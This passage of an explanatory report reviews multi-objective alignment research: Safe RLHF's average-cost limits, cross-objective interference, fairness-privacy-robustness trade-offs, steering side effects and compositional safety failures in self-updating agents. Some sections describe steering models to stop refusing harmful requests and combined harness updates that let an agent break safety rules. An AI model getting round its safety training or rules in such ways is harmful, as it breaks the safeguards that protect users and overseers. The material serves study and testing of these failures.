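maximise the average of *R*, subject to *C* ≤ 0 for every answer

They couldn't enforce this for every answer the model might give, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

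maximise the average of *R*, subject to (average of *C*) + *d* ≤ 0

The constant *d* sets how strict the limit is. Training raises the average of *R*, minus λ times the left-hand side of the limit. The multiplier λ grows while the average cost is too high and shrinks once it is low enough. At any moment, the model is therefore training on a weighted sum, but the weight on harm depends on how harmful its recent answers were.

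The team applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and added new adversarial questions from the second round on. The share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges found the final model more helpful. The team also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate ones improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

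This advantage did not carry over to every setting. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, another open model, in several ways on a dataset from the same research group:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 2.3 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.5 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.2 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.5 | 84% |

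Safe RLHF made this model more helpful but no safer. The rows for training on one objective show a strong trade-off.

### Limits on the average and on each answer

A limit on average cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones within a single dimension. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one answer is unsafe. In the paper's experiments, the small model Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.9 after Safe RLHF training, well within the limit, but 23 per cent of its answers still had a cost above zero.

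Peng and colleagues replaced *C* in the penalty with the larger of *C* and 0, so that a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The share of answers rated safe by the cost model used in training rose from 77 to 91 per cent for Llama3.2-3B and from 91 to 96 per cent for Alpaca-7B. GPT-4, which judged the models on other questions, rated fewer answers safe, but the share still rose from 46 to 69 per cent for Llama3.2-3B and from 51 to 72 per cent for Alpaca-7B.

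Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that an average over a sample may be low by luck. They hold back some questions, measure the trained model's cost on them, and release the model only if

mean cost + *t* × (standard deviation / √*m*) ≤ 0

where *m* is the number of held-back questions and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the mean cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5. At 95 per cent confidence, 100 questions give a bound of 0.33, so the method returns "No Solution Found". With 400 questions and the same results, the bound is −0.09 and the model passes. But the guarantee still covers only the average cost, so it wouldn't rule out Peng and colleagues' example.

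Later work has changed other parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier, and *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to models that also handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

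*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer scores 0 for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A mildly unsafe answer can still get a higher reward than a safe but less helpful one. For example, an answer scoring 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets 0.6, while a fully safe answer that is half as helpful gets 0.5. In a controlled comparison with OpenAI's earlier training, the new method made answers safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But the earlier training rewarded the model for refusing the right requests, so the experiment changed both what the reward measured and how the scores were combined.

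### Compromises that fixed weights miss

Even a developer who tries every possible set of fixed weights may never find some good compromises. Suppose training can produce only three policies, where a policy is a model's rule for choosing answers, and every answer from a given policy gets the same scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 |
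| B | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If *w* is the weight on helpfulness, A's total is 20 + 70*w*, B's is 90 − 70*w*, and C's is always 50. For any *w*, A or B totals at least 55, so C never has the highest total. Yet C is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A developer who maximises helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness score of at least 50 would choose C.

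The weights fail here because the set of achievable results isn't convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, but none of the three policies achieves the midpoint between A and B, which is 55 on each objective. C lies below the line between A and B, so maximizing a weighted sum can't select it.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, study a family of combinations that can select such policies:

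(α₁*r*₁^*p* + α₂*r*₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*), with *p* ≤ 1

The αs are weights that sum to 1. When *p* is 1, this is a weighted sum, and as *p* falls, the lowest score has more influence. With equal weights and *p* = −1, A and B each score 32.7 and C scores 50. As *p* approaches −∞, only the lowest score counts. Requiring that score to reach some level is the all-must-pass rule with the same pass mark on every dimension.

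The three-policy example is a stronger objection to weighted sums when single answers can do serious harm than when only the average matters. A language model can mix policies, and when every mixture is possible, the achievable averages form a convex set. If the model follows A for half of its answers and B for the other half, it averages 55 on both objectives and beats C, but half of its answers have a harmlessness score of only 20. A minimum average harmlessness of 50 would even let the model follow A in four answers out of seven, for an average helpfulness of 60. A minimum for each answer would select C.

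Mixing also causes a problem for fixed weights. With equal weights, every mixture of A and B totals 55, so maximizing the total doesn't favor the mixture that just meets a limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) warns against assuming that a fixed weight can always replace a limit, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy".

### Nine methods and falling accuracy

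Training can also raise the total score while lowering the scores on some objectives. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They tested nine ways of combining objectives. Five act on the rewards, including fixed equal weights, a changing multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF, and He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA. The other four, including MGDA, act on the gradients. They used nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets covering mathematics, instructions, code, safety and summaries, but did not test every method on every model.

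The main tests used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct. Clarity is 1 if the response marks its final answer and sets out steps. Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average training response so far, so the length limit tightens as responses get shorter.

With fixed equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose from 0.02 to about 0.50, then fell to 0.36. Clarity meanwhile rose to 0.99, and responses shrank from 989 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113. Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15 per cent of its range while another improves. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

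Reinforcement learning is often unstable, so accuracy might have fallen even without the other objectives. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone. Its accuracy finished at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak, compared with a drop of 0.141 when they trained on all three objectives. Most of the larger drop therefore came from training on the objectives together. When they trained the model on conciseness alone, it learned to give two-token responses and got every problem wrong.

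Interference depended heavily on the model, and neither model size nor the choice of method alone explains where it occurred. Eighteen of the 19 cases were on two versions of Qwen2.5. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods, counting Lu and Jiang's own correction, improved all three objectives. Of the other two, fixed equal weights caused interference and PAMA failed to learn the task. Among larger models, accuracy on mathematics fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B-IFT but rose on Qwen3-8B-Base, from 0.31 to 0.80 in one test and from 0.49 to 0.95 in another.

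### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang show that a small training step raises the score on an objective when that score has positive covariance with the total score, meaning that answers with above-average totals also tend to score above average on that objective. The step lowers the score when the covariance is negative.

The derivation is short. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a question, *s*(*y*) the answer's combined score, and *r*(*y*) its score on one objective. An idealised training step of size η multiplies each probability by e^(η*s*(*y*)), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For a small η, e^(η*s*) is close to 1 + η*s*, so the new probability is approximately

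*p*(*y*) × [1 + η(*s*(*y*) − average of *s*)]

Multiplying by *r*(*y*) and adding over all answers gives the new average of *r*. The change from the old average is

change in average *r* ≈ η × average of [*r* × (*s* − average of *s*)] = η × Cov(*r*, *s*)

Suppose the model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the weights are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for conciseness:

| Answer | Accuracy | Conciseness | Combined score |
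|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.60 |

Average accuracy is 0.5 and the average combined score is 0.56. The covariance is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × (0.52 − 0.56) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × (0.60 − 0.56) = −0.02

Training therefore lowers accuracy. A step of size 1 reduces the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.48, and ten such steps reduce it to 0.31. The average combined score rises throughout. If the accuracy weight were above 4/9, accuracy would rise and conciseness would fall.

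The sign also depends on which answers the model already gives. Suppose it gives a third answer, both correct and short, 20 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. The new answer has a combined score of 1, and the covariance between accuracy and the combined score becomes +0.019, so the same weights now raise accuracy. If a model sometimes finds short, correct solutions, training can reinforce answers that are good on every objective, which may partly explain why models differ so much. The probability of the best answer also matters in Lu and Jiang's analysis of longer training, but they say that other quantities in the analysis require too much computation for modern language models.

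The law explains only some of the measured declines. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42 per cent of training questions, and helpfulness ended slightly below its starting value. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, yet accuracy fell well below its peak. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the law covering only one small step. That is probably not the whole reason, because a long series of steps with positive covariance should have kept raising accuracy. The idealised step also changes each answer's probability freely, whereas real training changes parameters that all answers share. In addition, the covariances came from training questions, while the accuracy figures came from test questions.

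### Correcting the weights

Lu and Jiang's correction, COVER, monitors a closely related covariance for each objective and raises the objective's weight whenever a running average of that covariance is below a target. It never lowers a weight directly, though an objective's share of the total shrinks when another weight rises. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target gave these results, averaged over three runs:

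| | Fixed equal weights | COVER |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost from the peak | 0.149 | 0.101 |
| Final accuracy | 0.358 | 0.435 |
| Final conciseness | 0.959 | 0.859 |
| Response length (tokens) | 116 | 189 |

The correction reduced the fall by about a third but made responses somewhat less concise. The target was 0.40, but the covariance for accuracy usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33 to 74 per cent of the total. With a target of 0.15, near the top of the usual range, it did no better than fixed weights. The improvement on MATH-500 may therefore come largely from steadily increasing the weight on accuracy, rather than from detecting when it needs to increase.

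On a coding dataset, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 with COVER, compared with 0.141 without it, though the output was again less concise. COVER worked less reliably on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where only a target of 0.10 both consistently reduced the fall in accuracy and led to higher final accuracy than fixed weights.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about safety. In the safety dataset, harmlessness was 0.999 out of 1 both before and after training, so it had almost no room to improve. The score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, and politely worded instructions for a crime might pass it. COVER still raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 70 per cent of the total, because an objective that can't improve has a covariance near zero, which the method treats as a sign that the objective needs more weight.

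### What the total conceals

The summarising test shows how completely a total can conceal interference. Lu and Jiang rewarded coverage (how much of a reference summary the model's summary includes), faithfulness (how much of the model's summary appears in the reference) and conciseness. With fixed equal weights, the scores changed as follows:

| | Coverage | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Average |
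|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.241 | 0.155 | 1.000 | 0.465 |
| After training | 0.054 | 0.794 | 0.944 | 0.597 |

Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The average improved even though coverage fell by more than three quarters, so a developer who watched only the average would miss the drop. With a pass mark of 0.2 on coverage, the model would pass before training and fail afterwards. COVER didn't prevent this collapse, so the coverage score was more useful as a warning than as a signal for adjusting the weights.

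Cross-objective interference is therefore stronger evidence against relying on total scores than against using separate ones. In the benefits adviser's failure, by contrast, every score stays high and the claimant still loses his payment. Lu and Jiang measured each objective every five training steps, so a developer with the same records could have kept the version of the mathematics model from just before its accuracy began to fall.

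## Studies of how fairness, privacy and robustness affect one another

Researchers can train a model for several objectives at once, or they can improve one quality with a standard technique and measure the effect on another. Cresswell's 2025 review collects studies of the second kind for all ten pairs among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimates.

### A search for harmful effects

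The review is deliberately selective and concentrates on a few common techniques for each quality:

- fairness: adjusting the data, the training or the decisions so that groups get more similar results
- privacy: differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record
- robustness: adversarial training, in which the model also learns from inputs altered to fool it
- explainability: methods such as LIME, which imitates a complex model near one input with a simple formula
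- uncertainty: conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent

The conflicts that Cresswell found, in both directions for every pair, come from published work on these techniques. Four of the pairs give an idea of the range:

| Pair | Harm in one direction | Harm in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and explainability | Private training makes explanations less faithful to the model | Explanations help attackers work out whose records the model learned from |
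| Privacy and robustness | Privately trained models resist altered inputs less well | All six defences in one study made such privacy attacks more successful |
| Robustness and uncertainty | Adversarial training makes the sets of possible answers larger | Altered inputs break the guarantee behind the sets |
| Explainability and uncertainty | An explanation can make an unsure model look confident | A set of conflicting answers is harder to explain than one answer |

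The result on six defences comes from experiments, while the claim that a set is difficult to explain rests mostly on argument. Some conflicts hardly need an experiment to show them. For example, checking fairness by race requires collecting data on race, which can conflict with privacy.

Cresswell deliberately left out beneficial effects, taking "a risk management viewpoint". Cresswell reasons that if a search limited to a few techniques still finds harm for every pair, harm must be common. But the search shows only that harmful side effects are easy to find, not how often they occur, because it doesn't count the studies that found no effect or a benefit. Cresswell also reports few effect sizes, but does advise practitioners to estimate the likelihood and severity of each effect, since some are small enough to accept.

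### How private training costs small groups accuracy

The effect of private training on fairness has a well-understood mechanism. Each training example has its own gradient, the change that would reduce the model's error on it fastest, and this tends to be large when the model is badly wrong. The usual method of differentially private training, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in a batch.
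2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a limit *C* to size *C*.
3. Average the results, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and change the parameters accordingly.

Clipping multiplies a gradient *g* by min(1, *C*/size of *g*), where *C* is the size limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of size 0.8 is unchanged, while one of size 4 shrinks to 1 and has a quarter of its original influence.

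Under-represented groups often have larger gradients, because the model has seen few similar examples and still gets them wrong. Suppose a batch contains 95 examples from a large group, each with a gradient of 0.8, and 5 from a small group, each with a gradient of 4. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, they add up to 76 for the large group and 20 for the small one, which is 21 per cent of the combined total. Clipping each gradient to at most 1 reduces the small group's total to 5 and its share to 6 per cent. The added noise then obscures the small group's total far more than the large group's.

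In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97 per cent on 8s and 99 per cent on 2s, which remained plentiful. With differentially private training, it was 77 per cent on 8s and 98 per cent on 2s. If the test contained all ten digits equally and the others behaved like 2s, overall accuracy would fall only from 98.8 to 95.9 per cent, so most of the loss on 8s would be invisible without a separate score for each digit.

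Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points, but together they lowered it by 20. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the large gradients of the 8s outweigh the noise, and that without noise, even clipped gradients can gradually adjust the parts of the network that other digits don't use. With both, the clipped gradients are about as small as the noise. A developer can't avoid the problem by dropping one step, because the privacy guarantee requires both.

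The same study found larger accuracy losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both of which it had made scarce in the training data. However, the groups with the least data do not always lose the most accuracy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles despite having few pictures of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes one case in which private training reduced accuracy more for men than for women, although the ordinary model was less accurate for women. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), attributes the gap between groups to clipping, unequal group sizes and differences in how strongly each group's features show in the data.

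According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, the privacy method PATE produces smaller gaps than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data, then uses their votes to label the data that trains a final model.

### How fairness training exposes small groups

Fairness training can in turn weaken privacy. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained decision trees on law-school records, first normally and then with a constraint. For people with the same true outcome, the tree's error rate had to be almost equal for white and non-white people. Race and outcome together divide the records into four subgroups. The researchers then tried to tell whether a given record had been in the training data, a test in which guessing succeeds half the time:

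| Subgroup's share of records | Attack success, ordinary tree | Attack success, fair tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| 13.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| 81.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Average, weighted by share | 52.5% | 53.4% |

The subgroup with 2.7 per cent of the records lost by far the most privacy, and the ordinary tree had also been least accurate for that subgroup. The average in the last row barely changes because the safety of the largest subgroup offsets the exposure of a small one, within a single dimension.

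The fairness constraint raised the tree's accuracy for this subgroup from 43.4 to 54.3 per cent on the training records, but only from 10.8 to 11.8 per cent on new ones. The tree had met the constraint largely by memorising these people's records, and the attack worked because memorised records are easier to recognise. The constraint also improved fairness much less than the training results suggested. The largest gap in error rates fell from 23.6 points to 0.2 on the training records, but only from 16.5 to 11.2 on new ones. In shallower trees, which have less capacity to memorise, the constraint reduced privacy much less.

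A privacy tester could miss leakage that affects a small subgroup. Membership attacks typically apply a single threshold to how well the model fits each record. Chang and Shokri instead set a separate threshold for each subgroup, which raised the attack's success against the smallest subgroup of a fair model from 60.8 to 69.2 per cent on synthetic data.

### How adversarial training widens gaps between classes

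Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their error rates, also now history, differed greatly between cats and cars:

| | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Normal photographs, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacked photographs, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
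| Attacked photographs, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

The cat class lost the most accuracy on normal photographs and gained the least protection. The dataset has as many images of cats as of cars, so a shortage of cat images is not the cause.

Xu and colleagues begin their explanation with two clouds of points that a model must separate with a straight line. One cloud is compact and the other is spread out, which makes it harder to classify. Defending against small alterations amounts to drawing the line as if each cloud had moved towards the other. The best line for the moved clouds lies closer to the spread-out one, so the model misclassifies more of that cloud's points than before and fewer of the compact cloud's.

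Classes such as cats and cars aren't social groups, and Xu and colleagues only suggest that a face-recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less than others. But averages over classes can hide serious weaknesses, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) warns that they are particularly dangerous when the vulnerable class is an important one, such as "human". Researchers have since proposed many remedies, including giving weak classes more weight in training, and *GF-Score* (2026) measures robustness separately for each class.

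### Qualities that improve together

Adversarial training can also reduce unfairness between groups of people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then altered inputs such as age and working hours to cause errors. The results for a small neural network under the strongest attack, averaged over three runs, were:

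| Training | Balanced accuracy | Men's lead in "high earner" predictions | Men's lead in correctly identified high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial, with a fairness limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and for everyone else. With ordinary training, the attack widened the gap in predictions by 5.6 points. Adversarial training cut the increase to 0.6 points but left the gap that existed without an attack almost unchanged. Adding a limit on the gap then halved it, and the network still did better under attack than the one with ordinary training. Without an attack, the combined method lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 74.3 per cent.

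The last column, however, shows that with the fairness limit the network identified high-earning women more often than high-earning men, by almost as much as it had favoured men before. A perfect score on the first fairness measure doesn't rule out such a gap. Suppose half of each of two groups earn more than $50,000. A model predicts high earnings for all the high earners and no one else in one group, and for all the low earners and no one else in the other. Half of each group gets the favourable prediction, so the model scores perfectly on the first measure, but it identifies every high earner in one group and none in the other. A second fairness score reveals this gap, so using only the first is an omission.

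Privacy and resistance to tampering with the training data also seem to go together. Strobel and Shokri (2022) point out in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that both require a model not to depend too much on a few records. They call for only cautious optimism because privacy concerns the worst effect of changing one record, while a saboteur may change a group of records.

Fairness and privacy scores can also improve together because the model has become less accurate. Chang and Shokri tried a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training. On synthetic data, it equalised the error rates and reduced the attack's success on the smallest subgroup from 63.9 to 55 per cent, but it did so by lowering training accuracy for a better-served subgroup from 85.6 to 48.4 per cent. Someone who scored fairness and privacy but not accuracy would see only the improvements.

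The direction of an effect can also depend on the model and the data. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four model types on eight datasets. In this IBM study, reducing bias often lowered resistance to attacks but occasionally raised it, and no model type did best on every quality. Developers therefore can't rely on a published conflict or benefit without measuring it again on their own system.

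### Stability under different changes

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a single explanation for these conflicts. They treat each quality as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay stable under a particular change. Fairness requires stability when a protected attribute such as age changes, privacy when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data, and robustness when the surroundings change. Explainability requires stability under irrelevant changes and a predictable response to relevant ones. A model can improve its accuracy on familiar data by using any pattern that helps it predict. Qualities conflict when one requires the model to ignore something that another requires it to use.

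This account explains the effects of private training well. When a random batch of 256 digits contains only two or three 8s, accuracy on 8s depends on individual records, and privacy requires the model not to depend on them. The account also explains why privacy and resistance to tampering are compatible, since both require the model to stay stable when training records change. It is less useful for explaining why adversarial training reduces performance on cats more than on cars, which depends on how hard each class is to recognise.

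The proposed remedy is causal knowledge. A developer draws a graph of what causes what, then makes the model ignore only the unacceptable or unreliable paths. Binkyte and colleagues tested this on 6,000 simulated patients by predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days. Age affected readmission partly through laboratory results, which they treated as legitimate, and partly through insurance type, which they treated as unfair. Hospital policies also affected readmission, while each hospital's equipment produced patterns in the data that predicted readmission without causing it. The causal model used only laboratory results and the patient's hospital, and scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from more hospitals, scored best on robustness.

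The test is easier than it looks. The explainability score was the share of the model's behaviour that came from legitimate inputs, and the causal model used only those, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The fairness score measured how much predictions changed with insurance type, which the causal model never received. The privacy attack tried to recover the same variable, so removing it helped both scores. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge the points about explainability and privacy, and also that a real developer wouldn't have the true graph.

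The simulation also leaves out the small group and the gradient clipping that made privacy and fairness conflict in the earlier experiments. Its two age groups were equally common, and its privacy method added noise to the patients' data. It therefore can't show whether causal knowledge would protect a small group during private training. For now, the explanation of the conflict is better supported than causal knowledge as a remedy. A better test would use real data with a small group, a graph that experts had drawn without knowing the answer, and an attack that tries to infer whose records were in the training data.

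### Side effects in language models

Language models show similar side effects. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, fine-tuned four models to handle requests for private information more carefully, then measured the share of sensitive questions that each model handled properly. For Qwen2-7B, the privacy score rose from 0.741 to 0.790, while the fairness score fell from 0.668 to 0.542. Fairness fell in all four models. Privacy rose in three but fell in Llama2-7B, from 0.750 to 0.676, so that model got worse on both measures rather than trading one for the other.

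The team then searched for weights important to both fairness and privacy and set them to zero, without further training. Both scores rose in all four models, reaching 0.750 for fairness and 0.845 for privacy in Qwen2-7B. This is good evidence that the conflict came from the fine-tuning method rather than from the two qualities themselves. Qian and colleagues argue that removing the shared weights separates how the model handles fairness and privacy internally. That might explain why one no longer harms the other, but it doesn't explain why both improve.

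Newer studies examine steering, in which developers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce bias, reduce invented or unsupported answers, or stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They then measured the effects on other qualities, using 18 datasets in all.

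Steering models away from unsupported answers shifted their political leaning by up to 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Scores for social behaviour, such as not flattering the user, fell by up to 76 per cent. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 per cent, though this was a deliberate attack, not a safety measure. These are the largest changes among many combinations, so typical effects are smaller.

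Siu and colleagues also summarise the side effects in one number:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in the other scores)

If one score falls by 0.30 and nine others stay the same, entanglement is √(0.09/10), or about 0.09. Entanglement therefore understates a large failure, and it would have the same value if the score had risen by 0.30. The study also reports the separate scores, which show the size and direction of each change.

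*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even steering a model to be concise, a harmless style, made attacks on its safety training more successful. It also reports that a small correction could remove much of the safety loss caused by steering.

### Harm without a falling score

A full set of scores would show all the side effects measured in these experiments, provided that evaluators split each score by group or class and use more than one measure of fairness. This is partly because researchers design the studies to improve one quality and look for another that falls. If none falls, they count the method as a success and usually stop there, but these successes are where an interaction failure would be found.

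Cresswell's review describes one case that comes close, involving conformal prediction. Suppose a medical model gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses, and the list contains the right one for 90 per cent of patients in each of two groups. The model passes both a test of its uncertainty estimates and a fairness test that compares those rates. But if it is less accurate for one group, it needs longer lists to reach 90 per cent, perhaps five diagnoses instead of two. Experiments have found that people choose more accurately from shorter lists, so the doctors would make more mistakes with that group. Raising the rate for a group that had fallen below 90 per cent makes its lists longer, and so can make its treatment worse. A tester couldn't find this harm from the two scores, and would have to compare the lengths of the lists or, preferably, watch doctors use them.

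Language models need tests in which a single prompt involves two qualities, but such tests seem to be rare. Qian and colleagues used separate questions for fairness and privacy. Siu and colleagues removed prompts about hate speech and stereotypes from their refusal test so that it wouldn't overlap with their bias test. This makes each score easier to interpret but discards prompts that involve both refusal and bias. Cresswell calls for benchmarks that measure several qualities together, as do Binkyte and colleagues.

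A suitable prompt could be an ordinary request, such as a manager asking for a job reference based on notes that mention an employee's six months of sick leave. Omitting the illness protects the employee's privacy, and giving the correct dates of active work keeps the reference accurate. But doing both leaves an unexplained six-month gap, which may keep the employee from getting the job.

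## Tests in which parts pass alone and fail together

Few tests use prompts like the job reference, which involves two qualities at once. Researchers have more often tested combinations of parts, such as a memory and a tool, or a picture and a question. A tester can run one part alone and then add another, so these experiments can show that a failure comes from the combination rather than from either part alone.

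### The proof in symbols

Spera's proof fits in a few lines. Suppose a system has a set of abilities, and rules state which abilities together give it further ones. Let cl(*A*) be everything the system can reach from a starting set *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If *F* is the set of forbidden outcomes, *A* is safe when cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. Now take two abilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, one forbidden outcome, *f*, and a single rule:

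{*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*}

The rule applies only when both abilities are present. Therefore cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂} are both safe, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*} is not. The failure depends on a rule with two prerequisites. If every rule had only one prerequisite, anything two agents could reach together would be reachable by at least one of them alone, and separate checks would be enough.

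The mathematics is old, as Spera acknowledges, and logicians know the same pattern from rules of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*". Spera applies it to AI agents and works out some consequences. One is that removing an ability from a safe set never makes it unsafe, so a finite list of the smallest unsafe sets is enough to determine which sets are safe. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled abilities include every ability in at least one set on the list. Compiling the list is hard in general, but checking a new group against a finished list is quick.

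The proof shows only that such failures are possible. Spera also studied 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are harmless, like preparing an itinerary that needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The figure shows that these steps are common in practice, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to forbidden outcomes.

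The model also cannot represent protective parts. In the model, adding an ability can only extend what a system can reach, so no addition makes the system safer. Real agents often have parts that make them safer, such as a step that asks the user to confirm a payment, and removing one can make an agent unsafe.

### Updates that fail only together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures in working agents. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the surrounding software that supplies its memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some agents now revise their own harness as they gain experience, so an update that a developer accepted in March may end up running alongside another added in June.

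The team illustrates the danger with a banking example. A rule lets anyone in an authorised group use any account on a list. One update changes the agent's instructions and adds Bob to the group. Another changes its memory and adds an account called BoA to the list. Either update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use BoA. This is another instance of Spera's rule, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two updates and *f* is Bob's access.

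For each user request and pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent in four configurations:

- 00: neither update
- 10: the first update only
- 01: the second update only
- 11: both updates

They called a pair eligible if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and still did its task with either update alone. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule in the fourth configuration and the record of its actions showed that the violation needed both updates. For triples, they ran all eight configurations and required the agent to pass the seven smaller ones. They used three public benchmarks for agents:

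| Benchmark | Pairs tried | Eligible pairs | Failed pairs | Eligible triples | Failed triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Tests of every update and every pair would have missed all 18 failed triples. Testing every triple as well soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows quickly.

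The record of the agent's actions matters because language models can behave differently from run to run. If an agent broke a rule at random in 1.5 per cent of runs, regardless of its updates, about 1.5 per cent of eligible pairs would look like interaction failures when each configuration was run once. The rate found on Agent Security Bench is no higher than this, so the result there depends on how reliably the researchers traced each violation to the two updates.

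Filtering removed about three quarters of the pairs on AgentDojo and 94 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench. This filtering is appropriate because a violation after an update that was already unsafe would not be evidence about the effect of combining updates. However, it limits the rates to updates that passed separately. A careful developer would accept such updates, but the rates would apply to their own updates only if those resembled the ones in the experiment.

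That seems unlikely for AgentDojo. Its 600 pairs come from 60 variants of one banking task, a refund calculation, each run with ten combinations of updates. Every combination includes the same new tool and either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates. The 22 failures therefore involve at most ten distinct pairs of updates, and the 15 failed triples involve at most nine distinct triples. On Agent-SafetyBench, 2 failures in 11 are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 52 per cent, even if the 11 cases were independent.

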